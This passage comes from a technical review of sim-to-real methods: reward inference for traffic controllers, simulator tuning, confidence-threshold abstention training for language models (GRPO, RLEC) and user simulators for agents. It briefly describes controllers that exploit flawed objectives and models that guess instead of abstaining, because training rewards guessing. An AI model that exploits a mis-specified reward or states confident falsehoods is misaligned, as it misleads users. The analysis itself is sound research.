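Here Rₖ is the real return of probe k, φᵢₖ is the amount of cost i that the probe caused, and λ controls how strongly large weights are penalized. The method then retrains the controller in CityFlow with the inferred weights.

In the two-plan example, suppose the designers run both plans and learn only that their total penalties are 18 and 14. Solving 10a + 4b = 18 and 12a + b = 14 gives weights of exactly 1 on delay and 2 on stops. If plan A also causes near-collisions with a penalty of 3, its total is 21, and the same calculation gives weights of 0.92 on delay and 2.95 on stops. The hidden penalty shows up mainly as a higher weight on stops. This higher weight is useful if stops and near-collisions also occur together in other plans, but misleading otherwise.

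The second method, *multi-objective reinforcement learning*, trains a controller for each point on a fixed grid of weights and keeps the controller with the best real return. The third, *dynamic reward shaping*, uses the real returns so far to choose the next weights to try. The table shows DQN's regret (lower is better) on two of the networks.

| Network and objective | Direct transfer | Reward inference | Multi-objective | Dynamic shaping |
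|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullhead City (1 signal), efficiency | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Bullhead City, emissions | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Bullhead City, fairness | 8.42 | 1.59 | 1.95 | 1.11 |
| Bullhead City, safety | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Ingolstadt (7 signals), efficiency | 0.38 | 0.38 | 1.25 | 1.86 |
| Ingolstadt, emissions | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 1.35 |
| Ingolstadt, fairness | 2.79 | 2.79 | 6.19 | 3.23 |
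| Ingolstadt, safety | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.29 |

By the median over all networks and objectives, reward inference did better than direct transfer and the other two methods did worse. But reward inference could not have done worse, because it alone kept the pretrained controller among its candidates. Whenever retraining failed to raise the real return, it deployed that controller and tied with direct transfer.

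Across the 80 combinations of network, objective and controller, reward inference beat direct transfer in 42 and tied in 38. Dynamic reward shaping beat direct transfer in 43, and multi-objective reinforcement learning did so in 33. All three methods usually helped at single junctions. On the larger networks, reward inference and dynamic shaping each beat direct transfer in only 7 of 40 cases. In the other 33, reward inference tied and dynamic shaping did worse, but dynamic shaping would also have tied if it had been able to fall back on the original policy. The experiment is therefore good evidence for keeping the original policy as a candidate, but much weaker evidence for inferring the weights instead of searching for them.

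The measured regret also has causes other than a wrong reward. Direct transfer had some regret on every network even for the efficiency objective, which CityFlow can compute in full. Part of that regret probably arises because the oracle trained on SUMO's traffic as well as on the true reward. The oracle also isn't always the best policy. On the safety objective at the Hangzhou junction, it scored −0.839, while reward inference with DQN scored −0.792.

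### When the stated objective is wrong too

At that Hangzhou junction, the oracle let 1,011 vehicles through in an hour, with an average travel time of 402 seconds. The controller from reward inference let 1,965 through, with an average travel time of 97 seconds. The oracle had learned to avoid near-collisions largely by holding back traffic.

The same thing happened at the Cologne junction, where PressLight controllers gave the following results on the safety objective.

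| Controller | Objective | Near-collisions | Vehicles served | Travel time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct transfer | −0.787 | 1,292 | 1,995 | 57 s |
| Dynamic reward shaping | −0.626 | 1,026 | 1,995 | 52 s |
| Oracle | −0.362 | 74 | 1,001 | 371 s |

Reward inference scored −0.382 there, almost as well as the oracle, but it served only about half of the traffic. Dynamic reward shaping has much more regret by the benchmark's measure, yet most cities would surely prefer its controller, which reduced near-collisions by a fifth and travel times slightly. The safety objective has no term for vehicles served, and its weight on queues was evidently too low to keep a controller from achieving low regret while serving so little traffic.

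Al Rafi and colleagues had found a similar problem in the fairness objective. Their first version penalized only queues and unequal service. In gridlock no approach gets served, so service is almost perfectly equal, and a gridlocked junction scored better than one that was actually fair. They fixed this by adding a penalty for waiting time.

### Weighting simulator errors by their consequences

Reward inference changes only the reward weights, not the simulator's traffic. Two other approaches change the simulator so that policies trained in it make better decisions, even if its predictions do not become more accurate overall.

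A simulator with a lower average error can lead to a worse decision. Suppose a company chooses between two shipping options that actually earn 10 and 9. One simulator predicts 13 and 12, which is off by 3 on each, but the company still picks the better option. Another predicts 9.4 and 9.6, which is off by only 0.6 on each, and the company picks the worse option.

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2Act*, address this problem for simulators that a neural network learns from past records. Such a simulator may be accurate for common actions and poor for rare ones, so an error on a rare action can put it above a better one. During training, a second model gives each action a in state s a weight

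b(s, a) = exp(s·w_a) / Σᵢ exp(s·w_aᵢ)

where w_a is a list of learned numbers for that action. The weighted error of the simulator S is

J(w, θ) = Σᵢ E[ b(s, aᵢ) × ‖ y − S(x; θ) ‖ ]

Here x is a recorded state and action, y is what actually happened next, and θ is the simulator's parameters. Training alternates between the two models. The second model's update changes w to increase J, which shifts weight towards the actions with the largest errors, and the simulator's update then changes θ to reduce J.

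The method's stated aim is to correct the errors that change the ranking of actions, but its formula weights errors by their size, not by their effect on the ranking. In the shipping example, errors of 3 that leave the choice unchanged would get more weight than errors of 0.6 that reverse it. The method should still help where the largest errors are also the ones that mislead the policy, which is plausible for rare actions.

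The second half of the method trains the policy. For each state, it draws M slightly altered versions, lets the policy choose an action in each, and compares the predicted rewards with their average r̄:

L_group = −(1/M) Σᵢ ( S_r(s̃ᵢ, aᵢ) − r̄ ) × log π(aᵢ | s̃ᵢ)

S_r is the simulator's predicted reward, s̃ᵢ is an altered state, and π is the probability the policy gives to the action. Minimizing this loss makes actions with above-average rewards more likely. If the simulator overestimates every reward in the group by the same amount, the error cancels. The full loss also includes the shortfall from a target reward r*:

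L = η·L_group + ( r* − S_r(s, a) )

This term keeps the policy optimized for high rewards, and η sets the balance between the two. Cao and colleagues want to avoid the excessive caution that training against the worst case can cause.

They tested the method on three public sets of supply-chain records, scoring decisions by the sum of the on-time rate and a normalized profit, out of a maximum of 2. On the largest set, with about 165,000 records, their method scored 1.123, compared with 1.103 for the earlier system they built on. When they added noise, the earlier system fell to 1.034, while theirs scored 1.122. The gains without noise were similarly small on the other two sets.

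There is little evidence that the simulator improved on rare actions, which were the focus of Cao and colleagues' argument. Its overall accuracy on the largest set was practically unchanged, at 93.5 percent. The improvements they highlight are for the most frequent action in each set, and range from 0.05 to 0.8 percentage points. No policy ran in a real supply chain. Records also don't include what an untried action would have earned, so the policies' scores presumably depend on a learned simulator as well.

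### Tuning the simulator by real returns

*Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* proposes a more direct approach, which judges a simulator by how well the policy trained in it performs in reality. The simulator only has to make the same action look best:

argmaxₐ Q_sim(s, a) = argmaxₐ Q_real(s, a) for every state s

The simulated expected returns, Q_sim, can all be wrong as long as the best action is right.

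To get there, the method solves two problems, one inside the other:

θ* = argmax_θ J_real( π_φ(θ) ), where φ(θ) = argmax_φ J_sim( π_φ ; θ )

The inner problem is ordinary training, which finds policy parameters φ for a simulator with parameters θ. The outer problem changes θ to raise the policy's return in the real world. The simulator parameters can include reward weights as well as physical quantities such as masses.

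The difficult part is working out how a small change in the simulator would change the trained policy. At the end of training, the gradient g of the simulated return with respect to φ is zero. If θ changes slightly, φ has to change so that g stays at zero, which gives

dφ/dθ = −( ∂g/∂φ )⁻¹ × ∂g/∂θ

Multiplying this by the effect of φ on the real return shows which way to move θ.

Suppose a traffic signal's only setting is its green time φ, in seconds, and the simulated return is qφ − θφ²/2, where q is the traffic that benefits from the green light and θ is the weight on waiting at the side road. The gradient is g = q − θφ, so training settles on φ = q/θ. With q = 30 and θ = 1, the green time is 30 seconds. At these values dφ/dθ = −30, so raising the weight by 0.01 shortens the green time by about 0.3 seconds. If real trials show that a shorter green time would be better, the method raises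 θ. If the best real green time is 20 seconds, the method stops at θ = 1.5.

It could equally well have left θ at 1 and lowered q to 20. Different simulators can produce the same policy, so a wrong traffic volume can compensate for a wrong reward weight, and vice versa. The paper cites earlier work showing that adjusting the reward alone can make the policy optimal, even if the dynamics remain wrong. When several solutions work equally well, it suggests choosing the one that best fits the measured dynamics.

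All three tests were small and simulated. The first had three states and two actions, and the second had a single position to control. In both, the simulator started with random dynamics and reward parameters, and the outer loop improved the return in the target environment. In the third, a quadcopter had to hover at a given point. Its reward weights were already correct, but the simulated mass started at half the true value, so the policy hovered in the wrong place. The method corrected this. The final simulated mass was still wrong, but it produced nearly optimal flight, much as the rough pendulum estimates were good enough for training.

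Fine-tuning the quadcopter's policy directly in the target environment also reduced the gap, so the test doesn't show that adjusting the simulator is better. Adjusting the simulator may take less work when the policy is large, because a simulator often has only a few parameters that engineers would want to change. But the method needs new trials with the real system at every outer step, and it needs the real reward measured at each moment, whereas the methods in *Sim2Signal* needed only hourly totals. The search can also stop at a local optimum, and no setting will help if the simulator omits something the policy needs to learn. The adjusted simulator suits the task it was adjusted for, and engineers who reuse it for another task would have to check whether its wrong mass still does no harm.

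## Language models that answer or abstain: thresholds set by training penalties

A language model that either answers a question or abstains has only one switching point, unlike a traffic controller, whose reward weights imply more than anyone can list. The model's designers can calculate that point from the reward before training begins.

### The threshold in the reward

Suppose training gives a model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining ("I don't know") and −λ for a wrong answer. If the model has a chance q of being right, answering earns q − λ(1 − q) on average. By the cost-ratio rule, with a wrong answer as the event to avoid, answering pays when

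q > λ / (1 + λ)

Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 therefore give thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. A model that followed the rule exactly would answer only when its chance of being right was above the threshold, so its accuracy on the questions it answered would be above the threshold too.

With no penalty for wrong answers, the confidence threshold for answering is 0, so even a wild guess is worth making. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models state falsehoods because training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. *TruthRL* (2025) reports that abstention quickly fell to almost zero in training without a penalty, while a model trained with a penalty of λ = 1 kept abstaining on some questions.

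The reward sets the threshold, but the model has to estimate q, which it learns to do on the training questions. These correspond to the simulator, and users' questions correspond to the target environment. If the model's estimates are too high on users' questions, it will answer too often even with the right threshold.

### Stating the threshold in the prompt

A fixed penalty suits one kind of user. Someone stuck on a pub quiz may want every guess, while a pharmacist wants hardly any. Designers could train a separate model for each penalty, but it would be more convenient to have one model that reads a confidence target p in the prompt and answers only when its chance of being right is above p. To train it, they can vary the target from question to question and set the penalty to match:

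λ = p / (1 − p)

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried this on mathematics problems with a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Their method, Explicit Risk Thresholding (ERT), failed. The trained model abstained at about the same rate whatever target the prompt gave, and it declined too many questions even at a target of 0, where it should always answer. Wu and colleagues suspected that random targets made the training signal too noisy. Other researchers argued that a single model lacks the capacity to learn every risk preference at once.

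*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the failure to one division in the training algorithm.

### How GRPO erases the penalty

ERT used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training language models on questions with checkable answers. For each question, GRPO samples a group of responses, scores them, and gives response i an advantage

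Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − R̄) / σ

where R̄ is the group's mean reward and σ its standard deviation. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

In a group with six correct answers and two wrong ones, the mean reward is (6 − 2λ)/8, so a correct answer is 0.25(1 + λ) above the mean and a wrong one is 0.75(1 + λ) below it. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation, 0.433(1 + λ), cancels the factor 1 + λ, which is the only place the penalty λ appears.

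| Penalty λ | Intended threshold | Reward minus mean (correct, wrong) | GRPO advantage (correct, wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.5, −1.5 | +0.58, −1.73 |
| 3 | 0.75 | +1.0, −3.0 | +0.58, −1.73 |
| 9 | 0.9 | +2.5, −7.5 | +0.58, −1.73 |

The same thing happens in every group with exactly two different rewards. In the smallest such group, one answer and one abstention, GRPO gives the answer an advantage of +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. The average push towards answering is q − (1 − q), which is positive when q is above 0.5. So for any penalty above zero, training on these groups favours a threshold of 0.5. Without the division, the average push is half of q − λ(1 − q), and the threshold is λ/(1 + λ), as the designers intended. *TruthRL* also trained with GRPO, but it used a penalty of 1, for which 0.5 is the intended threshold.

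When a larger group contains correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions together, the penalty still affects the advantages. With four correct answers, two wrong ones and two abstentions, an abstention gets an advantage of −0.30 at λ = 1 and +0.42 at λ = 9. Both signs are correct, because answers to this question are right two times in three, which is above the threshold of 0.5 for λ = 1 but below the threshold of 0.9 for λ = 9. Such groups were rare in He and colleagues' training runs and became rarer. Late in training, most groups had only one reward value, which gives every response an advantage of zero.

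When ERT's group size was doubled to 16, more groups with all three outcomes remained on the mathematics questions, but the model still abstained at much the same rate for every target. The rarity of these groups may therefore not be the whole explanation. He and colleagues' own method, which omits the division, provides more direct evidence. When they put the division back, the model stopped distinguishing between targets.

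Two studies of probability forecasts found a related distortion. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) shows mathematically that dividing by the standard deviation makes overconfident predictions look better than they are, while subtracting the mean alone leaves the advantages roughly unbiased. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trained a model to forecast events, found that the division made the reported probabilities steadily worse while the share of correct top choices stayed about the same. Most of the damage was to calibration, which is how well the probabilities matched observed frequencies, and little was to how well they separated likely outcomes from unlikely ones.

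According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), the GRPO variant Dr. GRPO removes the division, while another variant, DAPO, discards groups in which every response has the same reward. DAPO's change would not restore the penalty's effect in groups with two different reward values.

Removing the division can also cause problems. *GDPO* (2026) trained a small model to call software tools, with one reward for the right call and another for the right format. Without the division, average accuracy was about the same (29 percent instead of 30), but the share of correctly formatted outputs fell from 76 percent to zero. He and colleagues used a single reward for correctness and found little difference in accuracy, which was 58.2 percent without the division and 58.5 percent with it.

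Even subtracting the group's mean reward has side effects. *TIAR* (2026) tested a higher reward for abstaining on hard questions. This raised the mean, which reduced the advantage of the few correct answers, and overall accuracy fell slightly.

### Keeping the penalty: RLEC

He and colleagues call their method RLEC, for Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Confidence Targets. It subtracts the group mean and leaves out the division, so a larger penalty now produces a larger update. However, the penalty is 1 at a target of 0.5, 9 at 0.9 and 99 at 0.99, so a few questions with high targets can dominate training.

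RLEC therefore multiplies all three rewards by (1 − p)ᵇ. At a target of p = 0.9, raising b from 0 to 1 shrinks the rewards from 1 and −9 to 0.1 and −0.9.

Rescaling doesn't move the threshold, so the choice of b shouldn't affect a perfectly optimized policy, but it greatly affected training. With b fixed at 0, the model soon learned to tell the targets apart, but its abstention rate fluctuated sharply. With b fixed at 1, it never learned to tell them apart. One likely reason is that at b = 1 a correct answer always earns 1 more than a wrong one, so the reward differences within a group without abstentions don't depend on the target. RLEC raises b steadily from 0 to 1 during training, which gives a strong signal early and smaller updates later.

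Half of the 30,000 training questions were mathematics problems, and half came from a version of HotpotQA, a reading task, that sometimes removes the passages needed for the answer. He and colleagues drew the targets at random between 0 and 0.9 and tested the models on eight benchmarks. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the 4-billion-parameter model's average abstention rate rose from about 19 to 49 percent, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68 to 81 percent. ERT, *TruthRL*'s reward and ordinary training without a penalty all produced results that barely changed with the target.

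An accuracy of 81 percent is still short of a 90 percent target, and the shortfall varies widely between question sets. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model met every target. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of questions about obscure facts, it missed them by an average of 38 percentage points. That works out to an accuracy of about 7 or 8 percent on the questions it answered, compared with 5 percent when it had to answer all of them. A higher threshold can't help much if the model's confidence is barely related to whether its answers are right.

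Control was much finer on competition mathematics. He and colleagues varied the target in steps of 0.01 up to 0.95, which was higher than any target in training. Abstention rose fairly smoothly with the target, and wrong answers disappeared much faster than correct ones. In another test, they let the 30-billion-parameter model write longer solutions, which made it better at mathematics. At a target of 0.9, it then abstained less often on mathematics problems, as a model with a fixed threshold should when it becomes more likely to be right.

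The evidence for the schedule itself is weaker. Keeping b at 0.5 throughout gave slightly better final scores for meeting targets, although the model took about 400 steps to separate the targets. He et al. preferred the schedule because it kept more of the model's ability to answer, but most of that advantage came from one small set of competition problems, and they trained each version only once.

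### Averaging the reward over thresholds

After ERT failed, Wu and colleagues tried a second method in which a separate rule, not the model, applies the threshold. The model gives an answer and a confidence c, and the rule withholds the answer if c is below the user's threshold t. Because t is unknown during training, the reward averages over all possible thresholds.

To see how this works, score an answer as y − t, where y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and score an abstention as 0. This is the penalty scheme above with b = 1. The system answers whenever t is at most c, so if every threshold is equally likely, the average reward is

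∫₀ᶜ (y − t) dt = cy − c²/2

If a model reports confidence c in an answer that is right with probability q, its expected reward is cq − c²/2, which is highest at c = q. A model with a 70 percent chance of being right earns 0.245 on average by reporting 0.7 and 0.225 by reporting 0.9. The model therefore does best by reporting the true probability, and the user can choose the threshold afterwards. Elkan similarly advises learning probabilities first and computing decisions from them.

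Wu and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model this way, on mathematics problems only. They also tried taking the confidence from the critic, a network that the training algorithm PPO uses to predict the reward. The table shows results on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, and on the factual questions of SimpleQA. "Ranking" is the probability that a correct answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one. "Confidence error" measures the gap between confidence and accuracy.

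| Model | BeyondAIME: accuracy | Ranking | Confidence error | SimpleQA: accuracy | Ranking | Confidence error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 29% | 0.72 | 0.63 | 6% | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Trained to report confidence | 40% | 0.90 | 0.18 | 6% | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Trained, critic's confidence | 39% | 0.88 | 0.06 | 3% | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 0.71 | 0.16 | 44% | 0.84 | 0.10 |

On mathematics, the small model ranked its own answers better than GPT-5 did, though it solved far fewer problems. Some of this skill carried over to factual questions, so Wu and colleagues' term for it, a transferable "meta-skill", is fair for the ranking. The confidence values transferred badly, especially the critic's, whose error rose from 0.06 to 0.67. With a threshold of 0.5, the model trained to report confidence made the wrong choice between answering and abstaining on 46 percent of SimpleQA questions.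 It could have answered only 6 percent correctly, so it must have given wrong answers to at least 40 percent.

He and colleagues compared RLEC with RLCR, an earlier method whose reward is equivalent to this average. They scored both by y − t, averaged over ten targets. RLCR did better with the smaller model (0.235 against 0.214) and RLEC with the larger one (0.261 against 0.236). They also report that the smaller RLEC model missed its targets by 0.013 on average, compared with 0.090 for RLCR. Most of this difference probably comes from the scoring convention, which counts a model that answers nothing as having zero accuracy. A model that met every target except 0.9 and answered nothing there would miss by exactly 0.090 on average. RLEC offers finer control, since the RLCR model reported its confidence only in steps of 0.1.

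### Do ordinary models follow a stated threshold?

Most language models were never trained with penalties tied to a threshold in the prompt, but a user can still state one. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested whether open models follow such a threshold. The main experiment used 12 checkpoints (saved versions) from three training stages of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts stated that a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t, so answering has the higher expected score when the chance of being right is above t.

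A model might abstain more under such a prompt because it is applying the threshold, or because the prompt mentions abstaining. To separate these causes, Moon independently varied the threshold and whether the prompt included a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain". The table shows the average abstention rate on 500 factual questions.

| Prompt | No scoring rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
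|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised abstention from 20 to 91 percent. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Someone who measured only the abstention rate at 0.75 might have concluded that the models had become very careful.

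The 93 percent abstention rate left little room for an increase, but abstention also failed to rise without the line, where there was plenty of room. It rose by at most 3.4 points in four other models that abstained on 38 to 66 percent of questions with the line. The decisions were also sometimes inconsistent. Without the line, an average of 13.5 percent of questions, and 40 percent for one checkpoint, had at least one reversal, such as an abstention at a low threshold and an answer at a higher one. A fixed estimate of q cannot produce such a reversal under the rule, though a stated threshold could conceivably change the model's estimate.

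Moon next told the models the probability that their answer was correct, so they didn't have to estimate it. The prompt showed the model its own answer, this probability, and the rule, then asked whether to submit the answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 checkpoints averaged 0.04. Two larger models scored higher, Qwen3-14B at 0.46 and Phi-4 at 0.31, but they hardly used the threshold when they had to judge their own answers.

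The models had some usable information about which of their answers were right. Moon asked each model whether its answer was correct, read off the probability it gave to "yes", and adjusted these probabilities using questions with known answers. A program then applied the threshold. At t = 0.5 this system answered 46 percent of questions and got 71 percent of those right, well above the accuracy the rule requires. The models with the extra line answered only 7 percent. When Moon made both answer the same number of questions, neither was clearly better at choosing which ones to answer. The main fault at t = 0.5 was therefore a misplaced threshold, which a program outside the model could largely correct.

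### Tests on larger commercial models

Larger models respond more to a stated threshold, though not accurately. Moon cites a later study by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more often as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four still scored worse than a model that always abstains.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) varied the threshold from 0 to 100 percent on multiple-choice questions with four options. At a threshold of 10 percent, GPT-4o abstained on 47 percent of the questions, according to Moon. A random guess is right 25 percent of the time, so the model should not have abstained at all. The prompt's wording also affected abstention. With the prompt written for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B abstained on less than 5 percent of questions at most thresholds. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the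 one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100 percent.

Most of the models named in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and results for newer models tend to report a single error rate. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) relays that figure from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis for a Google model that was unreleased at the time. It was the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45 percent of the questions correctly. A low rate under one scoring rule is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the model would abstain more if a user asked for 95 percent certainty.

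### Why RLEC succeeded where Moon's models failed

The two results are compatible. Moon's 12 checkpoints had no training that linked a stated threshold to a penalty. Moon and colleagues saw the same flat response in the models they trained without a working link. RLEC's training included that link, on thousands of questions and across nearly the whole range of targets. Its prompt also names the abstention reply at every target, so the wording effect Moon found can't explain the rise from 19 to 49 percent.

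The tests also differed. Moon used short factual questions, while He and colleagues included mathematics and reading tasks, where a model can check its work or notice that a passage is missing. RLEC's weakest results were on questions about obscure facts, which are closer to Moon's.

Moon also trained OLMo 3, one of the four models, to answer or abstain at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, using a different recipe and about 2,300 trivia questions. The trained model answered 31 percent of questions at 0.5 and none at 0.9. At a threshold of 0.3, where it should have answered more than at 0.5, it answered only 17 percent. A second version, trained on four thresholds, answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, with 64 percent at 0.3, 27 percent at 0.5 and 5 percent at 0.75. Covering more of the range evidently helped, although this version also had more training examples.

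Both versions were sensitive to changes in the prompt. When Moon added a request to keep the reply to a few words, the share of questions answered at 0.75 rose to over 90 percent. The models had learned to abstain in response to a particular prompt. The RLEC tests by He and colleagues used the same prompt as in training, so RLEC might have the same weakness.

Omitting GRPO's division by the standard deviation is not enough by itself to make a model follow the threshold. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B without this division, using three thresholds. Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced the share of trivia questions the model answered by only 2 percentage points. The share changed just as much for a control model that had the thresholds in its prompts but always received the same penalty.

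Terven and colleagues used a reward of 1 − t for a correct answer and −t for a wrong one. This is RLEC's reward with b = 1, the setting that also failed for He and colleagues. Terven and colleagues acknowledge that if every response in a group is an answer, changing t shifts all the rewards equally, and subtracting the mean removes the shift. Their training was also much shorter, with 504 questions, so the reward's scale may not be the only reason for the weak response to t.

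### Moving a threshold to new questions

A threshold that works on one set of questions usually works on more questions of the same kind. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) attached a small network to a language model to estimate, at every step of a written solution, the chance that the final answer would be correct. The system stops writing when the estimate falls below a threshold. They repeatedly split a set of mathematics problems in half, chose the threshold on one half to give a desired abstention rate, and measured the rate on the other. On average, the measured rate differed from the desired rate by less than 1.2 percentage points.

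This tests the abstention rate, which is easier to control than accuracy. The network's estimates were not accurate probabilities, but only the ranking of solutions matters if the aim is to abstain on the worst 30 percent. The ranking also transferred well between datasets. A network trained on school mathematics ranked solutions to olympiad problems almost as well as one trained on olympiad problems.

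To give a user 75 percent accuracy, a program needs accurate probabilities as well as the right ranking of answers by confidence. Moon fitted an external program's probability adjustment on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied it to PopQA, which includes many questions about little-known subjects. At a threshold of 0.75, the program answered 29 percent of questions and scored worse than always abstaining, and worse than the models did on their own with the "I abstain" line. When the adjustment was fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the program was too cautious, which did less harm. It still beat the models' own decisions at 0.5, with no clear difference at 0.75.

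Terven and colleagues found the same split between ranking and threshold with a more capable system. They trained a copy of Qwen3-14B to judge whether the original model's answers were correct, and calibrated its judgements on TriviaQA. On that dataset, this selector let through 31 percent of answers, of which 14.5 percent were wrong. The original model's own calibrated confidence let through 20 percent, of which 23 percent were wrong.

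They then applied it unchanged to NQ-Open, a set of factual questions based on real searches. There it had a ranking score of 0.79, compared with 0.65 for the original confidence, but it still scored below always abstaining. The table shows how often the answers it let through were right.

| Threshold | TriviaQA | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 84% | 54% |
| 0.85 | 89% | 66% |

Poor ranking alone doesn't explain the loss. The original model's confidence had a ranking score of 0.78 on TriviaQA, slightly lower than the selector's on NQ-Open, yet it still beat always abstaining. A more likely cause is that NQ-Open is harder. When the original model answered directly, it was right 57 percent of the time on TriviaQA and 26 percent on NQ-Open. If that were the only change, Bayes' rule would turn a probability of 80 percent on TriviaQA into about 51 percent on NQ-Open, because the event rate had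 changed, as in the stopping example. The selector, still assigning it 80 percent, would give the answer at a threshold of 0.65 when it should abstain.

Some of the loss may come from the grading, which required an exact match with a listed answer. In a sample of 150 responses, a human reviewer working with AI suggestions accepted 40 that exact matching had rejected, 19 of them on NQ-Open. With those corrections, the selector's average score on NQ-Open rose from −0.012 to −0.004, with an interval that includes zero. The selector may break even on that dataset, but there is no evidence yet that users would gain from its answers.

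## Agents trained with simulated users and synthetic tools

During a conversation, a customer-service agent decides whether to answer, when to ask for a missing detail, when to check before it acts, and when to try again after an error. Practising on real customers would be slow and costly, so developers often have a second language model, called a *user simulator*, play the customer. The tools and websites that the agent practises on are often synthetic too.

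### The user as part of the environment

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) train an assistant on conversations with a simulated user. The simulator receives an intent, such as making a text more concise, that is hidden from the assistant. It writes a first message, the assistant replies, and the simulator responds to that reply, continuing for up to five exchanges. Two other language models, which are given the intent, then score the whole conversation from 0 to 10, and GRPO trains the assistant on these scores.

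Before its reply at turn t, the assistant has observed oₜ = (u₁, a₁, …, uₜ). The next observation adds only the reply and the user's reaction to it, so

T(oₜ₊₁ | oₜ, aₜ) = P_user(uₜ₊₁ | oₜ, aₜ)

The user determines what follows each of the agent's actions, as the physics does in a robot simulator. A simulated user who reacts differently from a person therefore creates a dynamics gap. Suh and colleagues argue that role-playing models write such predictable messages that the transition from the agent's action to the user's reply is nearly deterministic. Real users rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated.

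### How a cooperative user could teach the wrong rates

Suppose an agent books train tickets. Each question adds 1 unit of customer annoyance, a wrong booking adds 10, and asking always reveals any missing detail. If the agent can't tell which requests are incomplete, it should ask every time if more than 10 percent of them are. Simulated customers might leave out a detail in only 4 percent of requests. The agent then learns to book without asking, which causes an average of 0.4 units of annoyance per request. If real customers leave out a detail in 30 percent of requests, the same policy causes an average of 3 units, while asking every time would cause 1.

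Checking with the customer before acting helps only if the customer sometimes says no. If the simulated customer approves everything, a check uses up a turn and never changes the result, so any penalty for long conversations will train the agent to stop checking. The effect on apologies is harder to predict. If simulated customers never get annoyed, an apology can't calm them, and how often the agent apologizes will depend on how the judges score apologies.

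All of this is inferred from the cost ratio. Neither of the two main comparisons of simulated and real users measured how often a trained assistant asks, checks or apologizes (Suh and colleagues; Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*). Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mention in *Not Every User Says It All* that their agents act without confirmation after training, but don't report how often.

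The choice of simulated user can change how often an agent asks for clarification. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) trained an agent with a reward for questions whose answers help a fixed reference model. With GPT-4o as the simulated user, the agent asked for clarification on 87 percent of ambiguous queries. With a 7-billion-parameter model it asked on 86 percent, and with a 3-billion-parameter model on only 46 percent. The paper attributes the drop to the smallest model's answers, which sometimes contradicted the intent it had been given, so even a good question earned little reward. This fault differs from being too cooperative, but it has the effect that the ticket example suggests, since the agent asks less often when questions earn less reward.

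### Assistants that differ only in their simulated user

Suh and colleagues trained copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and varied only the user simulator. The simplest simulator was a 14-billion-parameter model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on real users' messages from WildChat, a large collection of conversations with chatbots.

They then asked 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with an assistant's help. Each person chatted with two assistants side by side for at least five turns and chose the better reply each time. The assistant trained with the role-playing model won 50.6 percent of comparisons against the untrained assistant, no better than chance. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1 percent against the untrained assistant and 57.3 percent against the one trained with the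 role-playing model. Both of these results are statistically significant, though the preference is moderate.

The study with people included only the simplest role-playing simulator. Suh and colleagues tested two more realistic versions on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult tasks from real users, each with a checklist for judging the reply.

| Simulated user in training | Wins against the untrained assistant | Checklist items satisfied |
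|---|---|---|
| No training | | 51.1% |
| Role-playing model | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Role-playing model, real first message | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Role-playing model with personas | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned on real messages | 68.4% | 61.5% |

Starting each conversation with a real person's message closed about a third of the gap between the simplest simulator and the fine-tuned one. Some of the benefit of real data may therefore come from realistic requests, and the rest from realistic reactions to the assistant's replies.

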